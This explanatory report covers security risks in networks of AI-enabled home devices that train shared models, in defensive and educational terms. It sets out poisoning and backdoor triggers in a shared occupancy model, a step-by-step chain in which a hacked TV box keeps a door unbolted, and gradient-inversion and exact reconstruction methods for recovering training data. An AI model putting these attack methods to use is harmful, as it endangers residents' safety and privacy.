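# Securing networks of AI-enabled devices that learn from each other and update at different times

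## Connected devices that learn from each other

The Internet of Intelligent Things (IoIT) is a network of connected devices that run AI models and can act on, share or learn from what they sense. It grew out of the Internet of Things, the usual name for everyday and industrial objects with sensors and a network connection, such as thermostats, door locks, security cameras, heart monitors and strain gauges on bridges. Engineers who secure ordinary connected devices worry mostly about break-ins, for example through a weak password or an unpatched software flaw. When devices learn from each other, a device that no attacker has touched can also start to misbehave because of what it learned from the others, and inspecting that device alone may reveal nothing wrong with its software.

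### What makes a device intelligent

An ordinary connected thermostat measures the temperature and follows a rule that a programmer wrote. An intelligent one runs a model, which is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, that are set by training rather than by hand. The training software gives the model an example, such as an evening's motion readings from a flat, compares the model's answer ("empty") with the right one ("occupied"), and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the model usually gives sensible answers for readings that were not in its training examples. It is hard to tell from the parameters why the model gives those answers, which makes it harder to check for tampering.

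*AI Upgrades the Internet of Things*, in Communications of the ACM, defines these devices as having sensors, a small computer running AI algorithms, and either an actuator (a part that acts physically, such as a lock's motor) or a channel to other such devices or to a server that pools their data. The computer can be inexpensive. *From TinyML to Tiny Language Models*, Molloy's guide to the state of such hardware in 2026, describes a board costing about €35 that recognises spoken keywords without an internet connection. A matchbox-sized camera runs an object detector at thirty frames a second on about a quarter of a watt.

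Wachowicz and Cao (2025), in *GIS and the Internet of Intelligent Things*, list five traits of these networks: the devices depend on one another, have little power and memory, are found everywhere, work unattended, and often move. They present the interdependence as a strength. In their example, a traffic sensor detects congestion, and nearby air-quality sensors use its data in deciding whether to raise an alert. But an attacker who controls the traffic sensor also has some control over the alert, and because the devices run unattended, there may be nobody around to notice.

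### From two phones to the battlefield

Researchers were writing about an "Internet of intelligent things" by 2012, and a small experiment illustrates how such devices can learn from one another. *Genetic Programming for Smart Phone Personalisation* (Valencia, Haak and colleagues, 2014) describes software that let Android phones adapt their own apps by evolving programs. Each phone scored many small candidate programs, kept the best and recombined them, and occasionally broadcast some of its programs to nearby phones. The team tested two phones with two apps, varying how often the phones shared programs and how many they sent. Sharing cut learning time by up to two-thirds compared with a phone working alone.

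The phones exchanged working program logic. The software discarded candidates that plainly could not do the job, such as a location program that never requested a location, but this kind of filter will let through a harmful program that works.

Raja Jurdak, one of the experimenters, described the idea for a general audience in a 2016 article on the blog of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Tracking collars on livestock could swap what they had learned about movement whenever two animals met. Sensors on a remote bridge with no internet link could learn from their neighbours what a developing fault looks like. Jurdak then asked a question central to much of the security problem, "how does a device know which neighbouring devices to trust", and what would happen if someone joined the network to inject disruptive logic. He acknowledged that nobody had yet worked out a full answer, but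 suggested hard limits on what a device may learn. The bridge is a more worrying case than Jurdak suggested. Because faults are rare, a sensor may never have recorded one. Such a sensor gains the most from what its neighbours have learned, but has no fault data of its own to check it against.

Kott (2018), in *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things*, considered the problem on a battlefield, where some neighbouring devices are certainly hostile. Kott, of the US Army Research Laboratory, thought it reasonable to expect a million connected things per square kilometre when fighting in a large city. They would come from different manufacturers and would have learned differently, so none could rely on built-in assumptions about how another would behave. Kott went further than Jurdak in warning that false information may come from enemy malware on a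 friendly device, in which case knowing exactly who sent a message is not enough reason to believe it. Kott wanted devices to keep learning how the others behave during operations, which seems sensible, although an attacker who behaves well for long enough could presumably exploit it.

Running machine learning on small devices was already practical when *Internet of Intelligent Things* (Oliveira, Costa and Assis, 2024) reviewed the field. The review covers the combination of embedded systems, edge computing (processing data on or near the device that collected it) and machine learning. It surveys models compressed to run on off-the-shelf devices, a practice called TinyML. As more small devices run these models, each device also has more neighbours that it must decide whether to trust.

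### An apartment building with 1,000 devices

A hypothetical apartment building contains 1,000 connected devices. Five makers each supply 200 devices of a single kind. The thermostats, cameras and voice-assistant hubs jointly train a model that predicts when flats are occupied. The hubs, which give instructions to other devices, use the predictions to control the door locks, for example to bolt the door of a flat that has just emptied.

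| Devices, 200 of each | Help to train the occupancy model? | Part in controlling the doors |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostats | Yes | Only through the model |
| Cameras | Yes | Only through the model |
| Voice-assistant hubs | Yes | Instruct the locks |
| Door locks | No | Carry out the hubs' instructions |
| Cheap TV boxes | No | None intended |

The TV boxes matter too, because they sit in the same building and run software that few people think about. A burglar could read the occupancy model's predictions to learn which flats are empty, or corrupt those predictions, which may change what the hubs send to the locks.

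### How devices train one model together

Federated learning, which Google introduced around 2016 for mobile phones, trains a model by sending it to the devices and leaving their data where it is. The building's devices could instead send all their footage and readings to a central server for training, but residents would probably object.

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle. A server picks some of the devices and sends them the current shared model. Each device trains its copy on its own data for a number of steps, then sends back the difference between its new parameters and the ones it received. The server combines these differences into one change to the shared model, in the simplest case by a weighted average, and sends out the updated model for the next round. The training data stays on the device.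 If the device is a camera, for example, the server cannot inspect the footage to check whether the difference came from training on real scenes or was made up by an attacker.

Machine-learning papers usually use "update" for the change to a shared model that one device submits. This report calls that change a *contribution*, because most people use "update" to mean something else. Here, an *update* is new software or a new model that a maker installs on its own products, at times it chooses. Contributions come from hundreds of devices, any of which may be under an attacker's control, and a camera with the latest update can still send a harmful contribution.

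### Attacks on the model, and attackers who use AI

Poisoning means corrupting training data or contributions so that the shared model learns what an attacker wants. Chen and colleagues distinguish attackers who want to make the model worse from those who plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the building, the first kind of attacker might make the model get occupancy wrong so often that residents switch it off. A backdoored model might predict occupancy well for months but report "empty" whenever a camera records a particular pattern on a delivery bag. An accuracy test on ordinary days would miss the backdoor because the pattern would be absent.

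An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a trained model misinterprets it. Making one requires no access to the model's training. For example, a printed patch on a jacket can cause an uncompromised camera with an uncompromised model to miss the person wearing it. Retraining on clean data, if the defenders have it, removes a backdoor but may do little about the patch, because the weakness lies in how the model processes images.

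Chen and colleagues re-ran well-known poisoning attacks under more realistic conditions and found that the usual tests often overstate the danger. Several attacks that had looked reliably strong lost their effect, or damaged the model's ordinary performance enough to risk being detected. However, 11 of the 14 federated-learning platforms they compared, from companies and universities, listed no defence against poisoning.

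All these are attacks on AI models, which is often what "adversarial AI" means. The term can also mean attackers using AI to find flaws, write malicious code or steer an intrusion. Kott considered both. Enemies would feed misleading information to devices that learn, and enemy software agents would infiltrate the network, where defensive agents would have to hunt them with little human help. The two kinds of attack call for different defences. Someone with a printer and no AI can attack a camera's model, while an attacker with AI can target a TV box that has no model in it, for instance with an AI worm, self-spreading malware that uses a model to work out how to attack each new machine. An attacker could also combine the two by using AI to break into the cameras, then using the cameras to poison the occupancy model.

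### Many makers, shared learning and separate updates

Three features make the building harder to secure than 1,000 copies of one isolated gadget. They are at very different stages of arrival.

Homes commonly have devices from many makers. *SunBlock* (2024), a study of home network protection, relied on earlier research on 4,322 homes for its average of ten connected devices per household. It then built a typical set of ten from popular products, which carried eight brand names. This variety may offer some protection, since a flaw in one maker's locks is unlikely to exist in another's thermostats. But *Beyond Smart Homes* (2026), which examined 14,696 vulnerabilities in connected devices, found that products from the same maker tend to share the same kinds of weakness, because the maker reuses code and security practices from one product to the next.

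Chen and colleagues doubt that poisoning attacks are practical when they need 20% to 50% of the participating devices, because breaking into so many is costly. That objection is reasonable for a network of millions of phones, but in the building only 600 devices train the occupancy model, and 200 of them are cameras from the same maker. A single remotely exploitable flaw in those cameras could let an attacker take over a third of the participants at once.

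A device's brand is also becoming a less reliable guide to whose AI it runs. Google's *Gemini for Home* programme gives other camera makers a development kit with the same on-device machine-learning framework that Google's own Nest cameras use. According to TechInsights' *Google I/O 2026*, Google has since extended its ready-made designs to smart speakers. A flaw in a shared kit could affect devices from otherwise unrelated makers.

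Shared learning is common only within a single company's products. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes production systems at Google, Apple and Meta. Google's examples are mostly phone features such as next-word prediction on the keyboard. The clearest home example is the activation of Google Assistant, described in Google's *Your data stays private while Assistant's activation technologies improve*. Devices that listen for "Hey Google" can learn from stored recordings, and some home devices with cameras can learn from images of gestures, gaze and lip movement. Each device sends Google a summary of the changes to its model. It trains only while idle, plugged in and on Wi-Fi, and the feature is off unless the owner turns it on.

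Federated learning between devices from different makers, as in the apartment building, is still mostly research. Allayev and Rahman (2025), in *An Internet of Intelligent Things Framework for Decentralized Heterogeneous Platforms*, propose that sensors from different vendors learn directly from their neighbours, with no central server. In their simulation, each node starts with the temperature of its own area, estimates the rest, and averages its map with those of its neighbours. The design's three goals are reliability, low energy use and speed, and do not include resisting false data from a neighbour. Other studies are often just as far removed from conditions in a real building. Aribe and Cagande (2026), in *Benchmarking Federated Learning in Edge Computing Environments*, reviewed 308 papers and list a collection of handwritten digits among the most frequently used test data. Researchers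 are also still working out how to run federated learning on small devices. Zewe (2026), in *Enabling privacy-preserving AI training on everyday devices*, reports an MIT method that speeds up federated learning by about 81% and could help bring it to sensors and smartwatches.

Better algorithms may not bring makers together, either. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025) reports interviews with 21 people who had experience of federated learning between organisations. They stressed organisational obstacles, whereas the literature concentrates on communication and uneven data. Five competing device makers would surely face the same obstacles.

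Learning across makers needs attention now. Shared learning, broadly defined, is any arrangement in which what one device learns changes how others behave. This includes a hub that adapts to its household and then instructs another maker's lock. Hubs of roughly this kind already exist or are planned. ABI Research's *Apple’s Delay of Smart Home Display Launch Underscores the Importance of AI* (2026) dates Amazon's Alexa+, which offers more personalised responses and help around the home, to early 2025. Cult of Mac reports that the accessory maker Ugreen is planning HomeAgent, a line of home servers that interpret what happens in a household and act on it. They will support Matter, a common standard for smart-home products, and so work with hundreds of other makers' lights, switches and cameras. The occupancy model in the example is ahead of the market, but a hub that instructs another maker's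 device is much closer to what is available.

Devices from different makers update at different times because each maker decides when to repair its own products and when to stop. Wachowicz and Cao point out that updates sent over the network can keep interdependent devices synchronized, but this requires someone to coordinate the updates, and nobody in the building does. After a flaw becomes public, the thermostats may be safe within days while the TV boxes stay open to attack for months. Different update times also complicate shared learning, because devices with different software may train on different versions of the model or prepare their data differently. Daly and colleagues, writing from experience at Google, list differences in software version among the causes of "countless operational challenges" in training across devices. Google controls much of the software involved, an advantage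 that an alliance of five makers would not have.

*Safety, Security, and Privacy Threats Posed by Accelerating Trends* (2020) raises the questions of what weaknesses a particular collection of devices creates and who is responsible for telling the owners about them. In the apartment building, an attacker could use a hacked camera to unlock a door by way of the shared model and a hub. This route crosses three makers' products, and each maker could test its own device thoroughly without finding it.

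## Mapping who can influence which device

A defender can find indirect routes, like the one from a hacked camera to a door lock, by drawing an influence map, in which an arrow from one device to another means that the first can change the second's behaviour. The map also needs to include the device makers, the cloud services through which people control their devices, and the server that combines contributions to the shared model. An ordinary network diagram is a poor substitute because two devices on the same Wi-Fi may not affect each other, while a heater can set off a thermostat across the room without any network link.

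Five kinds of arrow cover most of the ways in which one device affects another.

| Kind of arrow | What passes along it | Example in the building | Usual reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Readings or predictions that another device uses | A camera's motion readings feed a hub's occupancy prediction | One flat |
| Contributions | Changes to a shared model | A thermostat's contribution alters the model on every hub | The whole building |
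| Instructions | Commands | A hub tells a lock to bolt | One flat |
| Physical effects | Heat, light, sound or movement that a sensor picks up | A heater warms a thermostat | One room |
| Updates | New software or a new model | The lock maker changes the software on its locks | All 200 of that maker's devices |

A map of 1,000 devices could have up to 999,000 arrows. Most would repeat the same patterns, so two drawings can replace most of them. One shows data, instructions and physical effects in a typical flat. The other shows contributions and updates, with one point per maker. A flat needs its own drawing if its residents have moved the sensors or written their own automation rules.

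Starting at the most sensitive device and working backwards is usually quickest. The lock takes commands from its hub and runs whatever software its maker installs. The hub depends on its own maker and on the occupancy model. The model depends on contributions from 600 devices, and each prediction depends on what the cameras and thermostats in that flat are sensing at the time. Anything in a camera's view, including the television, could therefore influence the lock.

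### From a TV box to a door lock

A burglar who wants a door left unbolted could use a TV box like this:

1. The burglar breaks into a TV box through a flaw that its maker has not repaired.
2. After the residents leave, the box turns on the television and plays a film of people walking around a room (a physical effect).
3. The camera opposite registers movement and passes its readings to the hub (data).
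4. The hub's copy of the occupancy model predicts that someone is at home.
5. The hub, which bolts the door when the flat empties, sends no instruction, and the door stays unbolted.

The burglar has hacked only the TV box. The camera, the hub and the lock all work as their makers intended, but the hub's maker assumes that movement means people, and the lock's maker assumes that the hub will bolt the door at the right times. These assumptions may be reasonable for a product tested alone, but a network of individually safe devices becomes unsafe when one device can make another's assumption false.

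The plan fails at step 3 if the camera is good enough to tell a film from a person. An arrow shows only that influence is possible, so someone still has to test how strong it is. If the camera trains on that evening's readings, its next contribution may also spread the mistake to other flats. One misled camera among 600 participants would probably make little difference, but all 200 TV boxes come from the same maker and may well have the same flaw, so a burglar who switched on all 200 televisions could mislead 200 uncompromised cameras at once.

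A sensible rule is to protect each device as carefully as the most sensitive device it can reach, or to remove one of the arrows between them on the map. The building's manager could insist on prompt repairs for the TV boxes, or have the hubs check for something a television cannot imitate, such as the residents' phones leaving the building.

### Automation rules that set each other off

The television is a hypothetical case, but researchers have found many similar chains in home automation rules. Each rule pairs a trigger with an action, such as "if the room is too hot, open the window". *On the Safety of IoT Device Physical Interaction Control* (Ding and Hu, 2018) examined 185 official apps for SmartThings, Samsung's home automation platform. Its tool, IoTMon, extracts triggers and actions from each app's code, then searches the app's written description for words about physical conditions.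 It identified seven physical channels, including temperature, motion and smoke, and four software channels, such as the home's "away" setting. IoTMon links two apps into a chain when one app's action affects a channel that triggers the other. In one chain, a heater raises the room's temperature, which triggers an app that opens the windows, so an attacker who controls the heater can open a window without using the window's own controls.

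Of the 185 apps, 135 had rules the tool could use, and those rules formed 162 distinct chains. IoTMon scored each chain by how much it differed from the trigger-action pairs within ordinary apps. It marked 48 as risky, and Ding and Hu confirmed 37 of them by hand. They describe the 37 as creating interactions that ordinary apps lack, which is close to what the score already measures, so it is safer to treat 37 as a count of unusual chains than of likely break-ins.

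IoTMon also does not account for where devices are, so it can predict that a heater in the bedroom will warm a sensor in the bathroom. *IOTSAFE* (Ding, Hu and Cheng, 2021) addressed this by operating real devices and recording which sensors reacted. In a three-room home with 33 devices, IoTMon's method predicted 130 physical interactions. The tests confirmed only 22 of these and found 17 that the method had missed. The interactions found included a coffee machine changing the humidity readings and a television changing the light readings. A map drawn from code and descriptions therefore needs checking in the actual rooms. The tests took two hours in this home, so it seems practical to test one flat of each type.

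Ding and Hu had suggested letting the window open only when someone is home. Later experiments showed how an attacker could get around that condition. A robot vacuum cleaner sets off a motion sensor, the home switches to its "stay" setting as if somebody were in, and a heater then raises the temperature until the window opens. IoTSafe detected the link between the vacuum and the sensor and prompted the user to add a further condition, which blocked the attack. A defender who adds a safety check therefore also has to map what can influence whatever the check relies on.

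Some chains need no attacker. *SHACR* (2026) describes an apartment entrance with three automation rules, none of which looks dangerous alone. One triggers the entrance's motion sensor as a side effect, a presence rule responds by setting a software flag, and an unlocking rule responds to the flag by opening the front door. *IotSan* (2018), another study of SmartThings, found 147 vulnerabilities in 76 configured systems, so such problems are not limited to a few unusual homes. A home with several automation platforms is even harder to check because, as Zeng and Du note, each platform has only partial information about the devices' states and may issue commands that conflict with another's.

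### Access that passes between makers' clouds

An arrow labelled "instructions" can stand for a long route. When a resident asks one maker's hub to open another maker's lock, the request may go from the hub to its maker's cloud, then to the lock maker's cloud, and then to the lock. The owner must first authorise the hub maker's cloud to operate the lock, which is called delegation. The hub maker's cloud may then let the owner share that access with a guest, and the lock maker has to rely on the hub maker to manage the guest's access properly.

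In *Shattered Chain of Trust*, Yuan, Jia and colleagues (2020) carried out the first systematic study of delegation between device makers' clouds. They built a partly automated tool that models the clouds' operations and searches for ways to gain unauthorised access, then used working attacks to confirm the flaws they found. According to Dark Reading's *Security Gaps in IoT Access Control Threaten Devices and Users*, they studied ten major clouds, including Google Home, SmartThings and Philips Hue, and found five serious flaws.

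One of the team's *attack demos* shows how the assumptions behind two systems can conflict. Google Home disclosed SmartThings device IDs to guests, apparently treating them as harmless labels, but anyone who knew an ID could impersonate that device in SmartThings. A former guest could therefore pose as a sensor and cause a smart lock to open, even after the owner had withdrawn the guest's access. Either practice would be tolerable without the other, but SmartThings relied on the IDs staying secret while Google Home disclosed them. Makers deployed or scheduled fixes for all the flaws the team reported.

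Fixing those flaws did not solve the general problem. In *Towards Tackling Application Logic Flaws through Autonomous Formal-Logic Modeling and Automated Reasoning*, Fang, Liu and Xing (2026) used a language model to turn written descriptions of access-control systems into formal models. They then used a model checker, a program that explores every state a formal model allows, to look for violations of goals such as "a removed guest cannot operate the device". They found 35 flaws across 27 devices. Thirty of the flaws were new, affecting 23 makers, and the team demonstrated all 30 on real devices.

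Several of these flaws involve two separate records of who has access. Aqara, for example, added support for the Matter standard to products that already had their own system for inviting guests. The researchers gave a guest limited rights to an Aqara hub. The guest got the hub's Matter pairing code from Aqara's cloud and used it to pair a controller directly with the hub. When the owner removed the guest in the Aqara app, the cloud deleted the guest from its list, but the guest's controller stayed on the hub's own list of Matter controllers. This left one of the map's two arrows from the guest to the hub in place.

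Owners cannot rely on their apps to show every controller that has access to a device. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden and Lost Control*, tested 11 Matter devices from eight makers and found six types of flaw in the controls that apps offer. Apps from Apple, Google, SmartThings, Tuya and others either listed only some of the controllers with access to a device or displayed names that a malicious user could fake. Matter 1.4.2, a later version of the standard, addresses part of this problem. Controllers can now check cryptographically that a device's administrators come from the makers they claim, according to Help Net Security's *What the Matter 1.4.2 update means for smart home security*. That should expose a forged brand name, but not a former guest who still has access through a genuine product.

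ABI Research reports that version 1.6 of the Matter smart-home standard lets Apple, Google, Amazon and Samsung manage a single network together, so owners no longer have to set up each device on every platform. This should simplify the map and leave fewer forgotten access permissions, because there are fewer separate lists to check. But an attacker who gains control of one platform may also reach devices that the owner had never connected to it.

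The lesson from these studies is to check access at the device itself. After revoking a guest's access, the owner or installer should confirm that the lock no longer accepts commands through any route the guest had, including local ones.

### One supplier inside several brands

Devices from different manufacturers can contain the same code, chips or models. An attacker who finds a flaw in a shared part can use it against devices from several manufacturers, so the map needs a node for each shared supplier.

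The Connectivity Standards Alliance, the industry body behind the Matter smart-home standard, publishes a free reference implementation, working code that makers can build on. Nino, Minning and Guan (2026), in *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance*, found seven flaws that someone with brief physical access to a home could exploit, three in the standard's design and four in how it is implemented. They opened a commercial smart plug, copied its memory in about 20 minutes, and found its private key there unencrypted. On a commercial hub, which they accessed through an exposed USB port, they found the root key for the whole Matter network, also unencrypted and stored in much the same layout as in the reference code.

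The root key is far more useful to an attacker than the plug's own key, because a visitor who has it can hide a small computer that poses as the hub and commands every device on that network, including any the owner adds later. One such relay delayed each command by about 9 milliseconds, too short for anyone to notice.

Nino and colleagues conclude that makers probably reused the reference code. The flaws could therefore affect many products. *An Analysis of Matter IoT Security Against International Standards and Regulatory Framework* (Losty and Mandalari, 2026) counts more than 288 manufacturers supporting Matter and 3,856 certified models. It is unknown how many of those products have the flaws. Nino and colleagues tested three commercial products, including one hub, and the standard lets each maker decide how to store keys, so some will have stored them more securely. The attack also requires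 someone to enter the home, which makes it harder to carry out widely than an attack over the internet.

Shared chips can cause the same problem at a lower level. Nino and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers extracted the full contents of flash memory from two chips, the ESP32-C3 and ESP32-C6, despite their advertised resistance to such attacks. A lock and a camera that used the same one of these chips would share the weakness, however carefully their makers had written the software.

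Cloud services are another common dependency. Device makers often build their products on a managed service such as Amazon's AWS IoT or Microsoft's Azure IoT, and write their own access policies for it (Jin, Xing and colleagues, 2022, *P-Verifier*). Even devices designed to work locally may keep cloud connections. *Beyond the Hype* (Losty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) monitored 25 Matter devices and found that many stayed connected to clouds run by their makers or by third parties.

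Products from different makers can also share a pretrained model. If two camera makers adapt the same model for detecting people, both products may inherit a backdoor planted in the original. A printed patch that hides someone from one camera may also work on the other, although further training could make it less effective. Google's development kit for other camera makers makes such overlap more likely. The two companies might share no other supplier, and a map with one point per brand would show them as independent.

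### Where an attacker can start

A threat model is a description of what attackers can do and what they want. To build one from the map, the defender marks each place an attacker might start and follows the arrows from there.

| Attacker's position | What the attacker has at the start | What the attacker could reach in the building |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Internet access, or a place within view of a camera | An unrepaired TV box and whatever lies beyond it, or one camera's readings |
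| Owner of one device | A working device, an account and probably the local network | The shared model, through one contribution in 600, and any access left over from earlier sharing |
| Compromised maker | The ability to send updates to 200 devices | For the camera maker, a third of the model's participants. For the hub maker, a third of the participants and instructions to all the locks. For the lock maker, the locks themselves |
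| Compromised supplier | A component inside several makers' products | If cameras and hubs share the component, up to 400 of the 600 participants and all the locks |

Attackers can move between these positions. An outsider who breaks into a TV box gains roughly what its owner has, and a guest who opens a device with a screwdriver may obtain a key that works throughout the flat. The supplier's position is the most worrying for shared learning, because defences against poisoned contributions commonly assume that most participants are honest, and an attacker there would control 400 of the 600 devices. An attacker in the lock maker's position could avoid the AI altogether, since a malicious update to the locks would work however well the occupancy model was protected.

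A threat model should also state what it assumes the attacker cannot do. Ding and Hu assumed that the devices and the platform were trustworthy and that only the apps might be vulnerable or malicious. The later IoTSafe paper allowed for compromised devices but still assumed that the platform was trustworthy. Yuan and colleagues examined the clouds that connect the platforms. A network found secure in one of these analyses could still be vulnerable in either of the others.

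Somebody also has to be responsible for the map. *Securing the Internet of Things in the Age of Machine Learning* (Restuccia, D'Oro and Melodia, 2018) pointed out that it was unclear who would make security decisions when a device's designer, software supplier, installer and network operator were different companies. In the apartment building, no maker can see all the arrows, so the job probably falls to the building's manager or a contractor. Either will need the makers to say what their products contain.

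### What an inventory of software and models can reveal

A software inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists the components in a product and their versions. Its main use is to expose shared suppliers. If the camera maker and the hub maker both list the same version of a video library, the manager can add that library to the map before anyone finds a flaw in it. When a flaw becomes public, the manager can look up which products contain that version instead of waiting for five makers to say whether they are affected.

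Matter already has a partial inventory in its compliance ledger, which hubs consult when a new device joins. The records that Losty and Mandalari reproduce include two entries for a single Orein product, one for software version 2.0, certified against the original Matter specification, and one for version 3.0, certified against Matter 1.4. Entries like these identify the product and its certified version. A bill of materials would also list the product's components.

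A software inventory may omit code that a programmer copied from a reference implementation and then modified. Even a complete inventory doesn't show whether an attacker can reach a vulnerable library, and two products with identical components may store their keys differently. It also doesn't record how the owner has set up the home, so someone has to inspect and test the building to find a guest who is still on a hub's access list, a rule that opens a window, or a television opposite a camera.

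An inventory of models should record which pretrained model each product started from, who supplied it, what data the maker used to adapt it and which version is running. The inventory can show that two brands depend on the same supplier, but it can't show whether a model contains a backdoor, because it doesn't record how the model responds to a trigger. Because the devices learn from each other, the occupancy model changes after every round of contributions, while the version number of the camera's software may stay the same for months. The inventory should therefore also record the training round, so that a manager who later discovers a harmful contribution can tell which devices received the resulting model.

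## Deciding what data and learning to share

Each contribution to the shared model, shown as an arrow on the influence map, also carries information about the home it came from. Stopping the contribution protects the residents' privacy and removes one way to poison the model, so a defender should find out what the sharing achieves before working out how to protect it.

Makers want shared data because one home is a small and unusual sample. A camera in a flat whose residents work nights learns little about people who leave for work at eight in the morning. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) describe the same problem for a phone keyboard maker, which would like to train next-word prediction on everybody's text messages, although many people would be reluctant to upload them.

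### Four choices

| Choice | Effect on accuracy | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep data on the device | The model can fit one household's habits but misses events that the household has never had | Nothing, unless someone breaks into the device |
| Share raw data | Usually the best, because the maker can correct labels and retrain on everything | All of it, to the maker and to anyone who breaks into the maker's servers |
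| Share contributions | Often close to training on raw data, but worse when homes differ greatly | Traces of the training data, sometimes enough to reconstruct it |
| Share only a model's outputs | Depends on how good each device's model is and which examples the devices label | Less detail, but often enough to tell whether a record was in the training data |

The gain in accuracy from shared learning varies by task, so a maker should measure it. The maker can train one model on a single flat's data and another with shared learning, then test both on weeks of data left out of both models' training. If the shared model is barely better, the devices should keep their data local.

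Data minimisation means collecting and sharing no more than the task requires. The occupancy model probably doesn't need footage. A camera could count movements every five minutes, pass the counts to the hub in the same flat, and delete the video. A maker could also train a model on recordings from paid volunteers and install it as an update. The residents' devices would then receive learning without sharing their own.

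The fourth choice is a form of knowledge distillation, in which each device runs its own model on an agreed set of examples and shares the predictions for other devices to learn to imitate. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, reports that distillation-based defences typically cut the accuracy of attacks that identify training records to about 50–55%, with only small changes in the model's own accuracy. Random guessing would be 50% accurate if half the tested records came from the training data.

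### How a contribution reveals its training data

Federated learning is less private than its reputation suggests. For example, a next-word model commonly has at least one parameter for each word in its vocabulary, and training changes that parameter only if the user typed the word. Anyone who can read the user's contribution can list the words by finding the parameters that changed. Bonawitz and colleagues gave this example in 2016, yet *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers on attacks and defences, still describes contributions as free of personal information in its introduction to the method.

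Recovering an image takes more work. In a gradient inversion attack, the attacker searches for an input that would have produced the observed contribution. The attacker is usually whoever runs the training server or has broken into it, and so knows both the model that the camera received and the contribution that it returned. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, describe the standard procedure:

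1. The attacker starts with a guess, such as an image of random noise.
2. The attacker trains the same model on the guess, which produces an artificial contribution.
3. A formula measures how far the artificial contribution is from the real one.
4. The attacker's software adjusts every pixel slightly to reduce that distance.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, typically about 10,000 times, until the guess stops improving.

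The attacker looks for the input x that minimises d(g(x), g\*), where g\* is the real contribution, g(x) is the contribution x would produce, and d is the distance between them.

Some models allow an exact shortcut for recovering a device's readings from its contribution. Suppose the first layer of a thermostat's model has a neuron that multiplies each reading by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and passes on the result if it is positive. Training on one record changes the bias by some amount s and each weight by s times the corresponding reading. If the readings are 21 degrees and 3 movements, and s is 0.2, the contribution contains the numbers 4.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Dividing the first two by the third gives the original readings, 21 and 3. When the device trains on a batch of records, the same division gives only a weighted average of their readings.

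A malicious server can get round the averaging by changing the model before sending it out. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets the neurons of the first layer to cut the range of possible records into thin slices. Comparing neighbouring neurons isolates the records in one slice, and an algebraic test then checks whether the slice holds exactly one. The attack recovered exact records from large batches of tabular data (rows of numbers, such as a thermostat's readings). Earlier attacks on such data left the attacker unsure which reconstructions were correct, because a wrong row of numbers looks as plausible as a right one.

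### When reconstruction fails

Early demonstrations made gradient inversion look easier than it is. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, found that some attacks relied on strong assumptions and became much weaker without them. But Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning To Invert*, broke several early defences, including compression of the contributions, by training a model to reconstruct data from them.

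The most reassuring evidence for camera owners comes from Valadi and colleagues, who tested a server that follows the rules but tries to learn what it can from the contributions it receives. They made the attack easy by limiting each contribution to one image and giving the attacker its label. The attacker still recovered nothing recognisable from three object detectors (YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet and DETR) in normal training. Of five modern image classifiers tested at full resolution, only Swin-T leaked a partial image. The study excluded attackers who have a generative model trained on similar pictures, and it covers only vision, so it offers little reassurance about thermostats.

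Malicious servers are more dangerous, but Wang and Li (2025) argue in *Hear No Evil* that their attacks cannot be both highly effective and hard to detect under realistic conditions. Many require an extra layer that the device's software would reject, or parameters with obviously artificial patterns. The stealthiest attack they examined can extract an image from a batch of 512, but it depends on batch normalisation, a type of layer that many newer models don't use. It also weakens when devices take many training steps before replying, because each step overwrites some of the server's tampering. The attack by Diana and colleagues also assumes that the device takes a single training step on all of its data.

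Wang and Li also built a check that a device can run before training. It takes five trial steps on 128 local examples and looks for abnormal parameters. This took less than a second on a desktop computer with a high-end graphics card. A hub might be able to run it overnight, but a thermostat may not be able to run it at all.

### Finding out who was in the training data

Membership inference is a less ambitious attack that tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. If a fall-detection model was trained only in the homes of people who had fallen, confirming that a record was used would reveal medical information. The attacker feeds the record to the model and checks whether the answer is unusually confident and accurate. This works because models tend to fit their training examples more closely than new ones. According to *Res-MIA* (2026), earlier researchers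 showed that contributions alone can also reveal membership, and studied how to tell whether a given device took part.

de Carvalho Bertoli (2026), in *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*, describes an attack that performed well in a 2025 contest run by NIST, the US standards institute. Four participants had trained models to predict the colour of soybean seeds from genes. The attacker played a server in league with one participant, and could see only the models' outputs. The attack combined eight signals of membership to decide which participant, if any, had used each of 73 records. It was right 53% of the time, against about 26% for guessing.

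An average like this can hide how exposed some records are. In a separate test on one participant's model, a simpler attack found 12 of the 13 training records while wrongly flagging at most one of 103 others. The attacker had an advantage because each record had 125,767 features and the models had trained long enough to memorise their few examples. An occupancy model with a handful of inputs should leak less.

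### Hiding each contribution in a sum

The server needs only the sum of the contributions to improve the model. Secure aggregation lets it compute that sum without seeing any individual contribution. In the method of Bonawitz and colleagues, each pair of devices agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one device adds to its contribution and the other subtracts from its own.

Suppose a camera, a thermostat and a hub need to add their values of 5, 12 and 8. The camera and thermostat share the mask 40, the camera and hub share 73, and the thermostat and hub share 26. All sums wrap around at 100, so 118 becomes 18 and −2 becomes 98.

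| Device | Private number | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 5 | +40 +73 | 18 |
| Thermostat | 12 | −40 +26 | 98 |
| Hub | 8 | −73 −26 | 9 |
| Total | 25 | 0 | 125, which becomes 25 |

Each device's contribution is a long list of numbers, and the device masks every one before sending it. Each masked number looks random to the server, but the masks cancel in the total across devices.

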